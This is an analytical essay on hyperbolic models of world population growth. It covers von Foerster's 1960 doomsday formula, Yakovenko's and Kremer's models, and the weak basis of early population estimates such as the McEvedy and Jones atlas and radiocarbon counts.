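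Von Foerster and his colleagues were more serious about the year. They wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, since they needed to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. They claimed Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Because population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, they concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population growth for at least three more generations.

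### The letters in Science

*Science* gave eleven pages of its 24 March 1961 issue to letters from critics and a reply from the three authors, which a library catalogue lists as Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), *Doomsday*. A second exchange followed in June. According to Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the work ridiculous and absurd, and the authors defended it with spirit. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) describes one objection, that the equation ignored practical limits on how fast the population can grow. The birth rates the equation required after 2007 show that this objection was right.

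"'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", a reply published in April 1962, continued the argument. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby includes it in his list *Papers on World Population*. In demography, a projection is a calculation of what would happen if certain assumptions held, while a forecast includes the claim that they will hold. Demographers often prefer to publish projections, which leaves users to decide whether to believe the assumptions.

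*Doomsday* contains both a projection and a forecast. Its subtitle is a projection, giving the date at which population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The confident passage about three more generations is a forecast. Readers who missed the "if" could easily take the whole paper as a forecast. In 1961, for example, the physicist Colin Keay told New Zealand newspaper readers in an article called *Future Of The Human Race* that scientists had forecast "standing room only".

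The call for birth control by von Foerster and his co-authors makes their forecast harder to judge. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK, which could be read as humanity heeding their warning or as evidence against their formula. If falling birth rates count only as heeding the warning, hardly anything could have counted against the formula. They theorized that a larger population would cooperate better and so grow faster, but population growth slowed even as people continued to cooperate on a larger scale.

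### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

For a while, later evidence seemed to support the formula. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner used the population of 1972 and a growth rate of nearly 1.9% a year. With B equal to 1, the time left is 1 divided by the growth rate, or 54 years, so the date was again 2026. In July 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby reported in the same journal that world population was "still ahead of schedule".

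These checks compared the size of the population with the curve, which is a slow way to find out whether growth is still accelerating. Between 1960 and 1975, the actual population grew by about 2% a year, while the formula predicted 1.7%. Over the next twelve years, the actual rate fell to 1.8%, while the predicted rate rose to 2.2%. The lead built up in the 1960s and early 1970s kept the population 7% above the curve in 1987, which hid the slowdown.

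The two lines crossed in about 1993, the year when both IBTimes UK and Head Topics say the formula stopped being accurate. By then the real growth rate was about half the formula's. Applied from 2010, with population growth averaging 1.2% a year between 2000 and 2020, von Hoerner's method puts the singularity in about 2091. The method would have kept giving the same date if growth had stayed hyperbolic.

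### Yakovenko's re-analysis

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He mainly used a graph of 1 divided by the population. If growth is hyperbolic with B equal to 1, the graph is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity date, so any departure from the pattern is easy to see.

Yakovenko found that the 1960 hyperbola does not fit all of the last two thousand years. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. From then until about 1700 CE, the growth rate rose slowly. He modelled this rate as a constant plus an amount proportional to population, a formula that also reaches infinity, but not until 3130. Around 1693, the yearly increase in population quadrupled. Growth from 1700 to 2000 fits a much steeper curve, which is very nearly hyperbolic after 1800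 and has a singularity date of 2030.

On this account, someone who fitted the best curve to all the data before 1700 would have missed by 1,100 years. The claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I therefore depends heavily on the estimates of early population used. For instance, the 1960 formula implies about 95 million people at the time of Christ, while most modern estimates range from about 170 to 300 million.

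Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. In his data, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. He proposes that fuel use and population each made the other grow, but both may have had a common cause instead. Still, a sudden change of curve around 1700 fits Garfinkel's idea of a one-off transition better than the idea of a single law for all of history.

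After 2000 the data turn away from the straight line. To describe this, Yakovenko replaced the hyperbola with a curve that follows it closely at first and then rounds off into a peak:

N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

This gives a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The 32 years set the width of the peak, and he notes that twice that, 64 years, is close to a human lifetime. He thinks population growth cannot keep speeding up once the time it takes becomes as short as a lifetime.

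Demographers expect a much later peak. The UN's central projection has population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024), and the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability of a peak this century. Yakovenko replies that the UN has been moving its peak earlier, that his date is roughly compatible with its low scenarios, and that a delay of ten or twenty years would be tiny on the scale of human history. In February 2026, his page on the research, *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, still gave 2030 as the date of the peak.

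Yakovenko's forecast already looks doubtful. His curve has population growth slowing to under 0.4% a year by 2026, but on UN figures it is still above 0.8%, and the world's population passed 8.23 billion in 2025. He fitted the curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's, so the growth rate is a better test of the forecast than the exact total.

The second half of his curve is much less plausible. Because the formula is symmetrical, population has to fall about as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062, a loss of 2.4 billion people in 32 years. Even if deaths averaged 80 million a year, up from about 60 million now, the forecast would allow only about 5 million births a year, compared with about 130 million now. Short of a catastrophe, this will not happen. The data up to 2023 support a slowdown, but the steep decline comes entirely from the choice of formula.

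### Two thousand years of data and the next sixty-six

The claim that doomsday lay only 4% beyond the data was true in years but misleading about growth. The 1960 formula implies that population doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1960, and that it would have to double infinitely many more times in the next 66 years to reach the singularity. The data covered growth rates of up to about 2% a year and did not show whether people could sustain 5% or 15%.

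The stated margin of 5.5 years was also much too narrow, because it covered only the uncertainty in fitting the formula to the data, not the chance that the formula was wrong. The date was also less certain than it looked. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette later tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000, and according to Yakovenko all three gave decent fits once the exponent was adjusted.

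The fit also did not confirm the theory about coalitions. Yakovenko lists several other ways to derive the same kind of equation. One assumes that a larger population raises the number of people the Earth can support, and another describes speculative bubbles, in which rising prices attract money that pushes prices higher. Testing the coalition theory would have required some measure of cooperation and evidence that growth rose and fell with it.

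The fit did show, at least for the centuries after 1700, that population growth had sped up in a way that neither an exponential nor an S-curve would have matched. IBTimes UK reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it was also more accurate than many demographers' projections. World population changes slowly, because most of the people who will be alive in ten years are alive already, so a curve that fits the recent past will usually predict it well for a while.

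Forecasters could not tell from the long record how the acceleration would end. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza also started from hyperbolic growth. The curve he proposed in 1996 follows nearly the same path as Yakovenko's through most of history, but then levels off at a stable population instead of collapsing.

Evidence that the trend would end had to come from outside the population totals. Von Foerster and his colleagues began their paper with separate birth and death rates, but combined them into a single growth rate before fitting the curve. Growth later slowed because parents in most of the world began to have fewer children, even as people lived longer. Birth records can show such a change much sooner than population totals, which show it only after the fall in births has outweighed the fall in deaths.

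## Michael Kremer's model of population and ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues attributed accelerating population growth to cooperation, which they could not measure. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer kept their equation but replaced cooperation with invention. His model is the best-known version of the loop Karnofsky described, in which more people have more ideas and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. Kremer tested it on population figures going back a million years and on five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another.

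### From ideas to people

Any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at once, although only one can use a particular plough at a time. Inventing the plough takes no more resources if ten million people will use it than if ten will. Economists call this property of ideas nonrivalry. Kremer also assumed that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on population size, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas.

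The other half of the model comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until it has used up any gain in the food supply. Kremer wrote output as

Y = A·p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. The amount of land is constant, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and output per person, A·p^(α−1), falls as population grows. If births and deaths always bring income back to the same level, ȳ, the population must be

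p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Population therefore grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Kremer put 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, at about a third, which he considered generous. At that share, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Technology itself grows at the rate g·p, where g is the inventiveness of the average person. Combining the two steps gives

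growth rate of population = g·p/(1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent, B, of 1. p includes everyone who can eventually learn of an invention, not just the people of one country. In Kremer's example, Belgium was richer than the more populous Zaire because Belgians were better able to use technology that others had invented.

The Malthusian half of Kremer's model has fairly good support. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compares countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Countries with better technology and more fertile land had denser populations, but their people were not detectably richer. Income estimates for those years are very rough, and the comparison doesn't test whether more people produce more ideas.

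The economist Ronald Lee had already combined the same two forces in 1988. Roodman points out that growth rates in Lee's version can keep rising forever without population becoming infinite at any date. In Kremer's version, population becomes infinite on a specific date because he chose different formulas for these forces.

### Why the loop stops

Kremer did not expect population to reach infinity. The simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly to better technology, but families can raise only so many children. As technology improves ever faster, births eventually fail to keep up and income per person rises. Population growth then slows because people in richer societies tend to have fewer children, not because of famine or overcrowding.

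Population growth was already slowing when Kremer wrote, and it has slowed much further since, as his fuller model would suggest. But Kremer left the calculations to later researchers, and his model did not predict when growth would begin to slow.

### The regression on 37 growth rates

Kremer assembled 38 estimates of world population, from 125,000 people in one million BCE to 5.3 billion in 1990. The early estimates are little more than guesses. He calculated the growth rate over each of the 37 intervals and compared it with the population at the start of that interval. Each extra billion people was associated with growth 0.524 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.026. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and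 0.82.

The table compares Kremer's estimates with growth of 0.524% a year per billion people.

| Interval starting | Population (millions) | Estimated growth per year | Growth on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 200 CE | 190 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
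| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

Growth after 5000 BCE was more than ten times what the line implies, but this hardly affects the fit because both rates are tiny compared with modern ones. The error still compounds over time. If the population had grown from 4 million in 10,000 BCE at the rate the line implies, it would have reached only 5.3 million by 1500, and the singularity would come in about the year 37,700. So the 92% mostly reflects how well the line fits the last few centuries.

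Kremer noted that random errors in the population figures should weaken the pattern, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. The intervals range from 10 to 700,000 years, and growth rates over short intervals are noisier. When he gave the long intervals more weight, the slope barely changed, at 0.504, but the share of variation explained fell to 62%.

A check for correlation between successive errors was less reassuring. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when those errors are unrelated, was 1.10 without the weights and 0.84 with them, so the line tended to miss in the same direction several times in a row. Kremer suspected that the relationship had changed around 200 BCE. He found no clear break at 1800 in the full data, but did find one when he left out the years after 1960.

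Roodman also identified a problem with how Kremer treated chance. A good decade leaves more people alive, and in this model a larger population grows faster, so the effects of chance compound over time. Kremer instead added one random error to each interval's growth, which probably understates how early or late a take-off could come. Still, Roodman credits him with the only earlier study in this literature to use proper statistical methods.

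Kremer also estimated B instead of assuming it was 1. His estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weights and on whether he included the years after 1960.

Data from before industrialisation provide a harder test of the pattern. Garfinkel points out that if population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown at a steady 2% a year, a regression on the whole period would still find B above 0, because growth was faster when there were more people. Using population figures only up to 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth (B = 0) and excludes Kremer's value of 1. Weighting by the length of the intervals raised B above 0, but this depended mostly on one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

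Birchenall's early draft *Population and Technology* (2007) reached a similar result by cutting off the population data at different dates. The data up to 200 BCE were compatible with hyperbolic growth, and if that trend had continued, the population would have reached today's level by the year 1000. The data up to 1500 showed no hyperbolic growth, and extending their trend gives fewer than a billion people in 2000.

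Kremer answered by averaging growth over long periods. On his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then to 1600. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in a comment on Garfinkel's essay. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, far too much, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano conceded that the argument depends on the figure for the year 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a believable rise of roughly a hundredfold.

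### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's second test compares regions that were cut off from one another, so it doesn't depend on a long series of population estimates. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, the sea flooded the land bridges between Eurasia and the Americas, and between Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island. If population density was about the same everywhere, the larger regions started with more people. They should then have had more ideas and been further ahead technologically when Europeans arrived.

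The regions' technological ranking in 1500 matched the model's prediction. The Old World (Eurasia and Africa) had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

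| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

For the last column, Kremer started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and chose the speed of growth that gave the right density for the Old World. The model then correctly gives almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania, but its density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual one. The chosen speed is also more than six times the slope from the regression. Kremer could narrow both gaps by assuming that the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million, and by treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate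 region, which would raise the model's density for the Americas to about 0.2.

If technology were unrelated to size, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five one time in 120. These odds are a reason to doubt coincidence, but they don't help to choose between explanations. Large landmasses also have more kinds of wild plants and animals. Diamond's account, in which Eurasia had the best species for farming and the easiest routes for spreading them, puts the Old World first without relying on the number of inventors.

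Birchenall therefore compared the Americas with sub-Saharan Africa alone. Both run north to south and had few species suitable for farming. Africa had more people and faster population growth, yet in about 800 CE the Americas had ten cities of more than 20,000 people and Africa had five. This is some evidence against Kremer's model, but cities are only one sign of technology, and many African societies smelted iron, which nobody in the Americas did before 1492.

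Birchenall also used genetic diversity to argue that most people lived in Africa before farming began, even though it began later there than in the other regions where it was invented. But genetic diversity reflects the size of the breeding population over a very long time, which can differ greatly from the number of people alive at any one date.

### Whether small populations lose technology

In Kremer's simple model, a small population invents slowly but never loses technology. Tasmania seems to contradict this, because archaeologists have found bone tools there that the islanders later stopped making. Kremer suggested that forgetting could outweigh invention in a very small population and even drive it to extinction, but he thought this mattered little for the world as a whole.

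The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a mechanism in 2004. As *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) explains, learners in his model copy the most skilled person they know. Most of them do worse, and a few happen to do better. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone surpasses the old master. In Henrich's equation, the change in average skill from one generation to the next is

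−a + b·(0.577 + ln N)

where a is how far a typical learner falls short, b is how much results vary, and N is the number of learners. If a is seven times b, a group of fewer than about 616 people gradually loses the skill, while a larger group improves it.

Even if Henrich is right, his effect is much weaker than the one Kremer needs. In Henrich's model, doubling a population from 1 million to 2 million speeds up learning by the same amount as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000. In Kremer's model, the larger doubling adds a thousand times as much to the growth rate as the smaller one. If the population growth rate rose with the logarithm of population, growth would keep accelerating but, as in Lee's version, would never become infinite at a finite date.

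Researchers also disagree about whether the effect is real. According to *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), Alexander Bentley and Michael O'Brien argued that the effect depends on assuming that exceptional results are fairly common and that learners strongly prefer the best teachers. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes showed that population matters much less under a different definition of a complex skill (*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, 2014). The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that some small groups maintain very complex tools, and Henrich replied to this objection, according to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* (2012).

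The evidence from Tasmania is disputed. A review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) points out that Tasmanians kept making stone tools, clothes and canoes, and argues that their culture did not become simpler overall. The 2019 study also reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four others. The planes flew further over successive "generations" only when each person saw one other person's work, perhaps because more examples were too much to remember.

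Other evidence favours larger groups. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024) cites experiments in which larger or partly connected groups were more likely to build on earlier work. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) reports that Pacific islands with more people also tend to have more complex toolkits, but that music and language do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations. Who learns from whom may matter as much as the number of people. That would weaken the link between world population and invention, since for most of history very few people could learn from distant strangers.

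### When each idea makes the next one harder

The simple model assumes that inventors improve technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. Kremer relaxed this using an equation from Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ

The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for new technology. It is above 0 if past ideas help, and below 0 if inventors have already made the easy discoveries and the next ones take more work. The exponent ψ is below 1 if people duplicate each other's work, and above 1 if they stimulate one another.

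Under Malthusian conditions A is proportional to p^(1−α), so the growth rate of population is proportional to p^B, with

B = ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ)

Growth accelerates if B is positive. The table uses an assumed value of 1 for ψ and two values for land's share of output. Kremer considered the lower share for an economy that also accumulates capital.

| φ | If technology doubles, a given population adds to it | B, land's share a third | B, land's share a tenth |
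|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | twice as much per year | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | the same amount | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| −1 | half as much | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| −2 | a quarter as much | 0 | 0.7 |
| −3 | an eighth as much | −0.33 | 0.6 |

Acceleration can therefore continue even if ideas become much harder to find, because the growing number of inventors makes up for it. How much harder they can become before acceleration stops depends on the importance of land. Roodman cites an estimate that φ is about −2.1 in the modern United States. With that value, B is very slightly negative if land's share is a third, but about 0.7 if it is a tenth.

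The result changes once richer families stop having more children. If population grows at a steady rate n and φ is below 1, technology growth settles at ψn/(1 − φ). Kremer used this relationship to estimate both exponents. If technology grows at 2% a year, population grows at 1%, and B equaled 1 in earlier times, then φ is 0.4 and ψ is 1.2. The same equation can then describe acceleration in the past and steady growth now, and it gives no reason to expect acceleration to resume unless higher output again leads to more inventors.

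Kremer also considered a rival explanation in which technological growth depends on the existing level of technology and not on population. To match the historical pattern, φ would have to be about 4. The doubling of technology after the Second World War would then have raised its growth rate eightfold, which did not happen.

### Crops, institutions and climate

Garfinkel doubts that invention was the main source of growth before the nineteenth century. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 CE seems to have come from fast-ripening rice from Champa (in what is now Vietnam), American crops, and farmers terracing hills and draining marshes. He suspects that climate and human evolution explain most population changes before farming. Institutions can also matter far more than population size, since for much of its history South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North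 Korea's. The industrial revolution began in Britain, even though China had something like 30 times as many people.

Kremer accepted that institutions explain most differences between countries and over short periods, but he expected their effects to average out over thousands of years. Christiano similarly treated the gap between Britain and China as noise. He thought models like these can easily be off by 500 years, so an industrial revolution that came to one region a few centuries before another is little evidence against them.

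Roodman replied to Garfinkel that economists use "technology" for anything that gets more output from the same inputs, including laws and customs. He argued that a larger population tries out more ways of organising itself, and others can copy the ones that work. Garfinkel was not persuaded that institutions accumulate like inventions. He added that if ideas get even slightly harder to find, the theory implies that a world with today's population and the technology of 10,000 BCE would soon innovate faster than we do.

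Roodman's broad definition of technology makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If technology includes new laws, crops and machines, any rise in population can count as evidence that technology improved. A direct test would need a separate record of innovations, to show whether they became more frequent as the population grew.

The spread of American crops after 1500 fits only part of Kremer's model. It is consistent with nonrivalry, since plants that farmers in Mexico and the Andes had bred later fed people in China and Europe. But the surge in population came from joining two long-separated stocks of knowledge, not from more people inventing more things. The surge occurred in the three centuries before industrialisation, the period Kremer's line fits best, and a merger on that scale cannot happen again.

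## What the figures for early population and output rest on

Kremer's evidence for a long acceleration consists of population figures for times when almost nobody counted people. Rome and China took censuses in ancient times, but most countries held their first modern census in the nineteenth century or later. Scholars had to estimate nearly all the earlier figures, and some of them did so by assuming a pattern of growth, so growth rates calculated from their figures may only reflect that assumption.

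### Deevey's figures for prehistory

A common source for population before farming is a 1960 *Scientific American* article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Deevey assumed that the area people occupied had grown constantly for a million years and that population density had grown too. Birchenall points out that these assumptions together make the growth rate rise, so Deevey's figures would show acceleration whether or not it happened.

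The assumptions are doubtful. Groups of foragers often died out and others later resettled their land, so a wider range does not necessarily mean a lasting increase in the area people occupied. Foragers today live at lower densities in temperate regions than in tropical ones, which suggests that density fell when people spread into cooler places. In 1968 Deevey himself said that his treatment of the subject "was not very professional".

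### The atlas of McEvedy and Jones

For later periods, most writers rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and Richard Jones. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined their methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He reports that McEvedy and Jones gave figures for Burma from 400 BCE, though their evidence was one count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871. They also gave figures for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, though they wrote that they had nothing to base a calculation on. They were open about this, and joked that they had "not often" pulled their numbers out of the sky.

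Many of the figures seem to come from rules of thumb. McEvedy and Jones gave 35% of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000, and they estimated that Austria gained exactly 250,000 people every half-century from 1650 to 1800. Their world totals for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BCE are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, which nearly double every thousand years. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces all of Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph. For the time before 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones relied partly on the population density of present-day gorillas.

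They also adjusted their totals to fit a curve. They put the world's population in the year 1 about 100 million below its level in 1000, and defended this by saying it fitted better on the exponentially rising curve that everyone agreed on. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben dismissed their figures for this reason. His own figures were not much more reliable, because he had drawn a curve through published estimates and extended it into the past.

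Guinnane also points out that McEvedy and Jones often estimated a country's population by judging what its economy could support. If they assigned larger populations to places with better technology, any correlation between technology and population density in their figures is partly a result of their method. This weakens Ashraf and Galor's study, which supports the Malthusian half of Kremer's model and is one of many that used the atlas.

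### How later datasets reuse earlier ones

Newberry surveyed the main long-run datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and found that very few, if any, are independent. Most authors slightly changed earlier estimates, which were themselves slightly changed versions of older ones. The table gives the sources behind four widely used series: Kremer's, those of the economists Angus Maddison and Brad De Long, and HYDE, a database of past population and land use.

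| Series | Where its early figures come from |
|---|---|
| Kremer (1993) | Deevey before 10,000 BCE, then mainly McEvedy and Jones until 1920 |
| De Long (1998) | Kremer's population figures, with output per person inferred from population growth |
| Maddison (2001) | Mostly McEvedy and Jones before 1500, with some revisions |
| HYDE 3.2 (2017) | Mostly McEvedy and Jones until the mid-twentieth century |

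Maddison improved on the atlas in places. Guinnane counts changes to 23% of its figures for the year 1000 and 40% for 1500, some of them large, such as a doubling of Peru's population in 1000. For most countries before 1500, though, Maddison's figures match McEvedy and Jones's only because he copied them.

Several economists have also cited a U.S. Census Bureau summary, which compares the atlas with other estimates, as a sign that the atlas's world totals are sound. But McEvedy and Jones said they kept their totals close to earlier ones, so the match with other estimates confirms very little. HYDE's compilers are more cautious, and put the uncertainty in their world population figures at 10% for 1800, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BCE, based partly on their own judgement.

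Estimates of output add another layer of guesswork. De Long noticed that between about 1850 and 1950, output per person rose roughly in a straight line with the growth rate of population. He used that line to work out output per person for earlier times from Kremer's population figures. In symbols, if N is population and n its growth rate, his estimate of world output is

Y = N·(a + b·n)

where he took a and b from the modern data. Any rise in n therefore raises output per person automatically. De Long's series cannot provide independent evidence that output accelerated, because an error in Kremer's population figures affects both N and n. The straight line also stopped working after 1950, when population growth slowed as people got richer, so there is little reason to trust it for 5000 BCE. The economist Robin Hanson built a model of past growth on De Long's preferred series, although Hanson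 (2000) replaced Deevey's figures with more recent ones.

Maddison avoided this problem by assuming that output per person stayed close to subsistence until 1500. That assumption is why a graph of his figures is flat before then.

Estimates of early output also depend on how a researcher values goods. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the economic historian Anton Howes cited a calculation by Gregory Clark of what English wages could buy. It showed living standards passing their medieval level only in the nineteenth century when measured by what a medieval farm labourer bought, but improving steadily from about 1500 when measured by what a middle-class American buys today. Howes added that even a spectacular advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in total output, because most of the economy was farming.

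### What an error of half does to the growth rate

The population estimate for the year 1 matters more than any other early figure, because that year divides the farming era into a long period before it and a short one after. Published estimates range from 170 to 400 million. The table uses McEvedy and Jones's figures of 4 million for 10,000 BCE and 425 million for 1500, and varies only the figure for the year 1.

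| Population in the year 1 (millions) | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 (McEvedy and Jones divided by 1.5) | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 255 (Biraben; McEvedy and Jones times 1.5) | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| 300 (United Nations, 1999) | 0.043% | 0.023% |
| 400 (highest estimate) | 0.046% | 0.004% |

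If the population in the year 1 was 170 million, as McEvedy and Jones estimate, growth sped up by almost two-thirds afterward, but if it was 255 million, growth slowed down. At 231 million, only 36% above McEvedy and Jones's figure, the growth rate did not change. An error in the estimate mostly affects the growth rate for the later period, because it is spread over 1,500 years instead of 10,000.

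McEvedy and Jones's figure is the lowest of the published estimates and produces the most acceleration. They chose it partly because it gave a smooth curve. The figure may still be right, but because of how it was chosen, the apparent speed-up before 1500 cannot count as an observation.

### Garfinkel's review

Garfinkel compared a long acceleration (B = 1) from the start of farming to the twentieth century with a one-off transition around the industrial revolution. Besides the figures Kremer used, he looked at archaeological reconstructions for particular regions, which he believed economists had not analysed before, and at estimates based on genetic diversity.

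Garfinkel added the world population figures one date at a time, starting in 10,000 BCE, and estimated the scale exponent, B, at each step. B was not clearly above 0 until about 1750, although it was clearly below 1. When he fitted whole curves to the data from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution, an exponential fitted better than a hyperbola with B = 1. When he included the 10,000 BCE figure, both fitted about equally badly. He gave these results little weight because he regarded many of the figures as close to armchair guesses.

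Most of the regional reconstructions showed a large, sudden rise in population, which archaeologists often attributed to the start of intensive farming. In many regions, population then stayed level or fell. Growth averaged over the few thousand years around the rise was about as fast as in the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE, so the reconstructions gave little evidence that growth had sped up by then. But Garfinkel read the curves off published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own.

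The genetic estimates turned out to be of no use. A reader pointed out that they measure the effective breeding population, which can shrink while the total population grows, for example when one group wipes out another and takes its land. Garfinkel agreed the reader was probably right.

Garfinkel's overall conclusion was that nobody knows much about growth rates before industry.

### Counting radiocarbon dates

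The regional reconstructions rely on radiocarbon dating, which measures the age of charcoal, bone and other once-living material. Larger populations leave more of this material behind, so the number of dated finds from each period gives a rough idea of how population changed, but not of its absolute size. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) applies this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Each laboratory measurement is compatible with a range of calendar years, so the paper converts each measurement into a probability distribution and adds the distributions together. It then corrects for the gradual loss of older material and fits an exponential curve.

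Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Earlier radiocarbon studies had found similar rates in Australia and in Europe, where people were by then farming or starting to farm. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had not raised the long-run growth rate, and that the climate or human biology had held it near 0.04% around the world. In *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016), the archaeologist Robert Bettinger welcomed their study, which he thought showed that careful work with radiocarbon dates can give reliable population trends.

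If the population growth rate stayed the same while population multiplied many times over, B was 0. The usual world population figures are compatible with a constant rate. Starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, growth of 0.04% a year gives about 400 million in 1500, close to McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 425 million.

Such slow growth requires births and deaths to be almost equal for thousands of years. Zahid and colleagues calculated that women would have needed an average of 4.11 children to sustain growth of 0.04% a year, and that an average of 4.15 would have doubled that rate. They inferred that whenever farmers had more children, more people must soon have died.

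The researchers checked their radiocarbon-based growth rate against world population estimates from an earlier version of HYDE, which gave 0.043% a year. They described the HYDE method as completely independent of theirs. It did not use radiocarbon dates, but HYDE relies heavily on McEvedy and Jones, who assumed roughly exponential growth, so the match is much weaker evidence than it appears.

The number of dated finds is also an imperfect measure of population. Without the correction for lost material, the growth rate in Wyoming and Colorado would have been 0.053%. Several of the sharpest peaks probably came from the curve that archaeologists use to convert measurements into calendar years. Christiano doubted that the method could track growth while people were changing how they lived, since farmers and foragers leave different things behind. A later study, *Why are population growth rate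 estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, questions what growth rates from radiocarbon dates measure.

Other studies have found that farming did bring faster growth. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared radiocarbon dates with the proportion of young people in cemeteries, which rises when birth rates do. Both measures indicated major population growth when farming arrived, followed by collapses across Europe. A 2023 study of the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, found that population rose markedly from about 8,100 years ago and peaked 600 years later. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) found that population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed pace about a century after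 the first signs of rice farming.

These results can fit the steady 0.04%. A population that grows by 0.35% a year for 200 years doubles. If it then stays level for 1,500 years, its average growth over the 1,700 years is 0.04% a year. Farming may therefore have caused a surge without permanently raising the growth rate. The surge would show that farming supported more people, but a forecast of further acceleration needs evidence that the rate stayed higher afterwards.

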